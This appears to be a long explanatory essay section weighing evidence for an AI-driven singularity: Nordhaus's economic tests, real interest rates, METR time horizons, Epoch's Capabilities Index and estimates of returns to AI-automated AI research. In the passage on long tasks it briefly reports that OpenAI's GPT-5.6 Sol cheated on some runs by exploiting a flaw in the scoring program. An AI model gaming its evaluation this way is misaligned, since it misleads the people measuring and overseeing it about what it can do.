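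A deeper difficulty is that total output is not a physical amount, as the introduction to Epoch AI's podcast episode with the Stanford economist Phil Trammell (*Epoch After Hours*) emphasises. Statisticians weight the growth of each product by what people spend on it. If AI services became a thousand times more abundant but so cheap that spending on them shrank, they would add less and less to measured growth. Nordhaus considers this weighting a strength, because abundance in one product does not mean abundance in general. He is right about the economic singularity he is testing for, but superhuman intelligence could arrive without taking a large share of spending.

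### Other models, other signs

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson praised Nordhaus for setting "a good standard for future efforts" but noted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible. He asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better. In Nordhaus's model, growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Computers improve by 10% a year regardless of how many there are or how intelligent they become, so the model omits the feedback that drives Good's intelligence explosion.

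Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined a route that includes such feedback. In this route, AI restores the link between output and labour that broke when families became smaller. Explosive growth would then come from faster invention as well as from replacing workers, and it could begin before information capital dominates the capital stock.

This affects the six tests unequally. Output growth must rise in any growth explosion, and Nordhaus's productivity test would normally detect that. But productivity can also rise for ordinary reasons. The tests based on shares and ratios are more specific to machines replacing people, but the direction of change to expect depends on the model. Rapid, sustained productivity growth together with a rising capital share would be much stronger evidence than either alone. By late 2026 the United States had a rising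 capital share and ordinary productivity growth.

### What real interest rates might reveal

Investors may anticipate a boom before it appears in output. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have proposed looking for such expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders must offer them a higher return. In the simplest version,

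r = δ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate, δ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because savings would be worthless to people who did not survive.

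Chow and his colleagues found that, across countries, long-term real interest rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. In a 2023 essay, they argued that the low rates at the time showed that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within about thirty years. Rates have since become weaker evidence against either outcome. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the ten-year real rate as neutral evidence when its tracker began in June 2026, and as mild evidence in July. The lab described the rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range.

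Nordhaus's own equation implies that the return on capital should rise without limit near the singularity. The return on a unit of capital is θ·Y/K, where θ is capital's share of income, Y is output and K is the capital stock. Near the singularity, θ approaches 1 while Y/K grows by about 10% a year. Nordhaus, however, wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as superintelligent capital accumulated.

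Even with the right sign, the test is weak when investors think a boom is unlikely. Suppose they expect growth of 2% a year for eight years and then 20% for two. With γ at 1, the ten-year interest rate rises by 3.6 percentage points. If they give this only a 10% chance and otherwise expect steady 2% growth, the rate rises by about 0.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A boom that begins after ten years hardly affects the ten-year rate, so longer bonds would be a better guide.

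People may also not behave as the equation predicts. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates. Most of the expected gains may go to a few people who already own capital. If AI is likely to bring valuable new goods, people may save to buy them. The test also assumes that investors understand AI well enough to forecast its effects and have enough money to move the bond market. High rates can also occur without a growth explosion following, as in early 2000, when American ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid about 4% above inflation.

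The AI boom could raise interest rates even if nobody expected a singularity, because companies need money to build data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead use that investment as evidence and calculate how large a productivity boom would match it. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend about double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter point out that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending is good evidence that they expect large profits. Those profits could come from an ordinary boom or from taking business from other companies.

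## Curves of AI capability

The effects of AI may show up late in economic data, but researchers can also test AI systems directly and plot the results against release dates. Most discussion is about two such plots. One shows the length of task that a system can complete, which has grown exponentially or faster. The other shows an index that combines many test scores and has risen in roughly straight lines. Both plots track the leading AI systems, so much of the difference in shape comes from the units.

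### How METR times a task

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the time horizon in 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. It therefore measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the system runs. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

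*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* breaks them down by length: 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the timings come from professionals with about five years' experience, who get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. The professionals are new to the code they work on, so someone who knew it well would probably be faster.

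Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a success curve to them:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants fitted for each system. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. If h is one hour and β is 0.69, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success, from 1:1 at one hour to 1:2 at two hours and 1:4 at four. These odds correspond to probabilities of 50%, 33% and 20%.

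Results on individual tasks are less orderly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR draws the horizons on a semi-log plot because they range from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to many hours in 2026. The points lay close to a straight line, and Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months (207 days). Up to March 2025, linear and hyperbolic growth in minutes both fitted much worse than exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential.

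### Why the doubling time got shorter

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend, with these doubling times (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gave them):

| Systems released | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

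The falling doubling times fit either hyperbolic growth or a single change of pace. One change could produce the whole pattern because each period includes the ones that start later. If the horizon had doubled every seven months until 2024 and every three months since, the doubling time for the period from 2023 would still fall between three and seven months.

The measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the systems had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

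A hyperbola is a stricter prediction than a short recent doubling time because it reaches infinity on a specific date. In the January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The hyperbola with k = 1 through these two points reaches infinity in the last week of January 2026, the same week METR published the table. A larger k makes that date later, so estimating the date requires a third point.

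METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provide one, although the tasks have changed again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If we take a working week as 40 hours and date the result to Astra's release in September 2026, the hyperbola through the three points has a k of about 12 and a pole in early 2031. If Astra's horizon were 30 hours instead, the three points would lie on an exponential with a doubling time of about 113 days, which has no pole.

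An error of that size is quite possible, since METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the latest systems. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is also longer than the 89 days in the January table, although the two figures come from different tasks. A single speed-up around 2024, followed by a roughly constant doubling time of three to four months, explains the record at least as well as a hyperbola.

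### Exponential, faster or S-shaped

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss assumed that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. He then calculated when each curve would reach two distant thresholds.

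| Ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The four curves fitted about equally well, so the data were consistent with both an early arrival and almost none at all. A researcher at METR replied that a straight line or a slightly steeper power law would probably fit the record since 2019 best. When Moss added the older systems, the scores were even closer together. However, all the smooth curves fitted awkwardly because the record has a visible kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024.

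Moss also tried a curve with a pole. His method starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows or shifts it to fit the data. The range barely moved, so someone who expected a pole in 2030 and someone who expected one in 2100 could both have kept their opinions after seeing the data.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the best-known case for an S-curve. It fits a logistic curve to 15 leading systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflexion point is 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow. The root-mean-square error against the measured horizons was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

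The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. An exponential that makes GPT-2's horizon ten times too long is off by less than a minute, but one that misses a three-hour horizon by 10% is off by 18 minutes. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so that a tenfold error counted equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and say they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not that it was happening.

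Later systems have ruled out the paper's simple S-curve. The curve's inflexion is in mid-2025, when the best systems had time horizons of between one and a half and two hours. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflexion, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the S-curve paper appeared.

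Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a system to work through a problem before answering. As the first component slows, the second takes over, and their product can look exponential for years. They put the inflexions at November 2024 and June 2026 and expected the forecast to fall below METR's exponential after about July 2026. By November 2026 the horizon had not levelled off. The model could still be right about how growth happens, because they allowed for further breakthroughs, each adding another S-curve. But then it can't predict a plateau without some way to predict breakthroughs.

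METR's objection to all such fits is that, until growth visibly slows, small errors in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

### Too few long tasks

METR's task suite is least reliable for the most capable systems, whose results would be the best evidence for or against a pole. The enlarged suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human timings for only five, and experts estimated the times for the rest. In a comment on Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that only about 60% of such estimates came within a factor of three of the measured time.

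There are so few long tasks that a handful of successes can move a time horizon by hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from under three hours to over twelve. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, objects that intervals this wide cannot distinguish systems whose abilities plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart. This objection does not undermine the trend over several years, but it may undermine claims that the pace changed within a year.

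In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. The June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain. Its horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the system cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or more than a year and a half of progress at the same rate, so a trend line that ends at any of the three depends partly on how cheating is scored.

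Adding longer tasks will reduce these errors but may bend the curve. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond about 30 hours. If it hardly rises between week-long and month-long tasks, a small improvement in AI will raise the horizon sharply, which could be mistaken for the approach to a pole. If difficulty rises steeply in that range, steady improvement will look like a plateau.

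The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the systems did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research requires these skills, and progress in them might be slower than on tasks that a program can check.

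Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The growth rates were alike, which suggests that some fields are only a few years behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes this for everyday work. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, and employees may give AI a different mix of tasks as it improves, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate of AI progress in general.

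### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures progress without converting it to human time. Its Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, using the equation

score = S(α·(C − D))

C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. S is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, so it can compare two systems that share no benchmark, provided that other systems' scores link their benchmarks.

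The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the rise sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to some 15 points a year. The pace has been roughly steady since then, at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch's own estimate for the two years to September 2026 is 14 points a year.

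This agrees with the kink in METR's data, but the two may share a cause that has little to do with the speed of progress. The first reasoning systems appeared in 2024, as did many new benchmarks for multi-step reasoning. If the newer tests favour what the newer systems do best, both lines will bend upwards even if the systems are improving no faster overall.

A second speed-up may have begun more recently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public systems alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the results for unreleased systems rule this out and show continuing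 acceleration. Outsiders would need several more releases to distinguish a single jump from continuing acceleration, and METR warned that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

### Straight or curved by choice

Epoch chose the scale's zero and the size of a point by convention, and on an earlier version GPT-5 scored 2.7 instead of 150. Changing the scale in this way, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves a straight line straight. But Epoch also chose the logistic curve S, and a different function would give different distances between the systems from the same benchmark scores.

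Suppose the index C keeps rising by 15 points a year. If we plot exp(C/10), progress becomes exponential and doubles every five and a half months. If we plot 1/(200 − C), it becomes a hyperbola which, starting from Astra's 167, reaches infinity in late 2028. All three indices rank the systems in the same order and, with a matching change to S, predict the same test scores. A claim that the index is accelerating, or that progress has become 1.9 times as fast, therefore depends partly on Epoch's choice of units.

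Time horizons have a better unit, because two hours is always twice as long as one hour, but a system with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and their estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly matched the logarithm of METR's horizons. The same results can therefore be plotted as ability rising in roughly a straight line or as the horizon rising exponentially.

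Even if the time horizon has a real pole, other measures of intelligence may stay finite, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out. An AI system that noticed and repaired its own mistakes might succeed at half of all tasks, however long they were. Its horizon would then be infinite, although it might be no cleverer than a competent person who can keep working on a project for years. In the paper's more realistic model, faster-than-exponential growth without a pole looks much more likely.

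Benchmarks scored as percentages cannot show a pole or even lasting exponential growth, because they stop at 100%. If a system that scores 80% halves its errors every year, its next scores are 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The yearly gains shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5, so progress appears to be slowing. Over the same period, the ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 4 to 9, 19 and 39, roughly doubling each year. Neither measure is more correct for every purpose, and faulty questions usually distort both near 100%.

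### A Tuesday in 2034

Most of these problems appear in a half-joking calculation by Cam Pedersen, a blogger. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, set out to find the date of the singularity to the millisecond. He collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI systems
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between major AI releases, inverted so that shorter gaps count as progress
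- the number of research papers on "emergence", meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems
- the share of code that AI writes for users of the programming assistant Copilot

To each he fitted the hyperbola

x = k/(T − t) + c

with separate constants k and c for each series, and tried a range of dates for the pole, T. If T is very distant, the hyperbola is almost a straight line over the period of the data. For four of the series, the fit kept improving as T moved further away, so they preferred a line. When he fitted all five together, the best date was also infinitely far off. Only the count of papers fitted best at a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034, so he used that series alone. He concluded, with some seriousness, that machines were improving at a constant rate and that only human excitement about them was accelerating.

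After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and openly reported that the date had not moved by a millisecond, since MMLU had no influence on it. But he compared the hyperbola only with a straight line, not with an exponential, and a hyperbola fitted to exponential growth also gives a date. When a quantity grows at a constant rate g, its slope also grows at rate g. The slope of his hyperbola grows at a rate of 2/(T − t), where t is the time and T is the date of the pole. The two curves therefore match most closely when the pole lies about 2/g years after the middle of the data. If the series on emergence is centred on 2023, ordinary exponential growth of about 20% a year is enough to put the pole in 2034.

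His conclusion about the machines is no more reliable, because of the units he measured them in. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code cannot exceed 100%, and he had only two data points for Copilot. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The gaps between releases cannot shrink below zero, so if he inverted them by subtraction, that series also has an upper limit. Only the count of papers could curve upwards without limit, so the other four measures could easily have looked linear even if the machines had been improving faster and faster.

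## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI progress can accelerate because companies have bought more chips or hired more people. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, so the most direct way to test it is to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Progress can still be rapid below 1 if something else is driving it, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

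### The loop as an equation

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard equation in the economics of research:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (the useful work it does per unit of computing), R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and lower if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if research effort keeps rising.

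Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate g_R. The growth rate of efficiency, g_A, then settles where β·g_A = λ·g_R. The returns to research are

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The equation becomes

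dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and growth follows the hyperbolic law, which has a pole. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth keeps slowing down.

In the example below, researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each further doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

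| r | 2nd doubling (months) | 3rd | 5th | 11th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 67.9 | never finish |
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | never finish |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 110 months |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 41 months |

If r is 0.8, AI still keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. By this equation, an explosion follows only if r is above 1, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

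### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues collected the best-known data for this and found that ideas were getting harder to find in many industries. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry sustained Moore's law only by spending far more on research. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings, so r was about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays far above 1, so falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. But better chips also require new factories,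 so this estimate does not show that software could improve explosively on its own.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated an r of 0.825 from the development of Stockfish, a chess program. Of the software they studied, chess had the best data. They also found that estimating returns by dividing growth rates probably overstates them substantially for chess. For American productivity as a whole, they found very little statistical evidence that the usual measure of research input affects output at all.

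Other estimates come from fields closer to today's AI. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs in several fields. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision. Tadepalli lists these alongside his own estimate and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

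| Estimate | Data | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

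Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. How far r exceeds 1 also greatly affects how soon the simple loop above reaches its pole. If efficiency starts out growing 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's central estimate, the loop takes about 17 years with r at 1.07 and a little over two years with r at 1.89.

Any real acceleration would presumably run into limits before progress became infinite. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

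Tadepalli's r of 1.07 is the growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, divided by the growth in AI companies' staff, 0.86. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. If research effort instead grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, r would be only 0.77. Whether an explosion looks possible therefore depends partly on whether chips count as research effort.

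### Whether scarce chips would stop the loop

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of automated researchers doubles but the number of experiments they can run does not, most of the new researchers may have nothing useful to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the one Nordhaus used for the whole economy, but between computing and research labour. With the stock of chips fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

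- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)·r must be above 1, where γ is the weight of computing in research.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

When σ is below 1, the chips cap research effort no matter how many AI researchers run on them. An explosion would then require ideas to keep getting easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

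The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell steeply relative to wages over this period, but the companies used so much more computing per employee that their spending on it rose relative to their spending on wages. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that computing and labour are good substitutes.

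Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading model. Leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

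In both versions, wages make up a shrinking share of research spending, but the relative price moves in opposite directions, so the same spending supports opposite answers. If computing is getting cheaper, this suggests that companies are replacing people with computing. If experiments are getting more expensive, it suggests that companies have to keep paying for experiments because people cannot replace them.

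The data are too poor to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

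The dispute is also about which experiments research needs, so better accounts would not end it. Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. This helps if small experiments show what will work in a large model, but not if researchers must test every idea at nearly full size, because developers also use the same algorithms to build a more ambitious leading model.

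Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary of their results, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. If that were all the progress available on a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1, and the loop would fade almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers found improvements for large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different improvements.

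OpenAI provided a small piece of evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving other work onto the chips, so they evidently had experiments waiting.

### While people still do part of the research

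The calculation of r assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asked what happens while people still do some of it. He divides progress into efficiency, as above, and capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks. The loop can sustain itself only if the returns on both are above 1.

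He estimates the returns on capability, r_C, from METR's time horizons:

r_C = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the horizon, and s is the share of that growth due to better software, about 46%. σ measures how easily extra work on one research task can replace work on another. The constant k converts a longer horizon into a larger share of automated work. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

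The central estimate of r_C is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

That result may overstate capability. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks in METR's suite that people had completed while being timed, and METR has few human timings for very long tasks. If long tasks make up much more of real research than of the suite, k is too high and automation will spread more slowly. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it cannot resolve the dispute about chips.

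### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

In 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on their own use of AI in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

Anthropic's main measure is an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". According to Tadepalli, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic built it by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far AI had automated it. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual categories.

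The index measures how much of the work AI has taken over, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and at no cost, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Tadepalli's formula gives a larger speedup because it assumes that extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work. With his central value for σ, the maximum speedup is about 2.2 times, which would require unlimited computing. Automating the remaining tasks, which AI may assist with but does not lead, would raise both figures.

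Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. The company says Claude writes over 80% of the code it merges, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

Anthropic also has a threshold for the speed of AI progress, a sustained twofold acceleration, and in September 2026 it reported that it had not met this threshold. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark results, with a margin of error that includes 2. But hiring and new chips can also speed up progress, so even a clear doubling would not show how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research.

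OpenAI mostly measures activity. By mid-August 2026, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, though researchers had more computing power available.

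An hour of agent time may produce much less than an hour of human work, and it is counted whether or not the agent succeeds. OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. They show that success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

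Ramez Naam, who disputed METR's trend for everyday work, considers OpenAI's results on real research tasks roughly flat and sees no sign of an intelligence explosion in them. If agents added the work of three researchers for every human researcher, progress should soon speed up noticeably, but Epoch's index was still rising at about its old pace in September. Either an agent's workday contributes far less than a person's, or the extra work had not yet reached released systems, or extra research effort yields little progress.

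All these figures come from companies that choose what to measure and when to publish. They have reasons both to impress investors and to reassure regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Staff estimates are no more reliable. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An experiment in 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

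### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a single test. Progress sustains itself if

r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimated from Epoch's Capabilities Index that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The choice of scale complicates claims that the index is accelerating, but it cancels out in this calculation.

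Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is already below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

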